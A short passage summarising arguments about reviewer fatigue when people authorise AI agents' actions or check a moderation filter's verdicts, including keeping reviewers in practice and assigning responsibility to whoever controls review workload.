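Mitchell and colleagues argue that reviewers may not adapt to agents as people learned to judge search results, because they must authorise an action, often with several steps behind it, rather than evaluate a page. Better displays would help but would not eliminate fatigue. Reid and colleagues suggest leaving some decisions entirely to people so that they stay in practice. On a stream, a moderator could judge a few messages each evening before seeing the filter's verdict, which would also show where the moderator and the filter disagree.

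Jarmak argues that responsibility for a bad message should follow control. The company can either give the reviewer the authority, information, tools and time to stop the message, or hold responsible whoever already has them. If a manager raises the limit from 90 messages an hour to 160 and a false accusation gets through, the manager should have to explain it.
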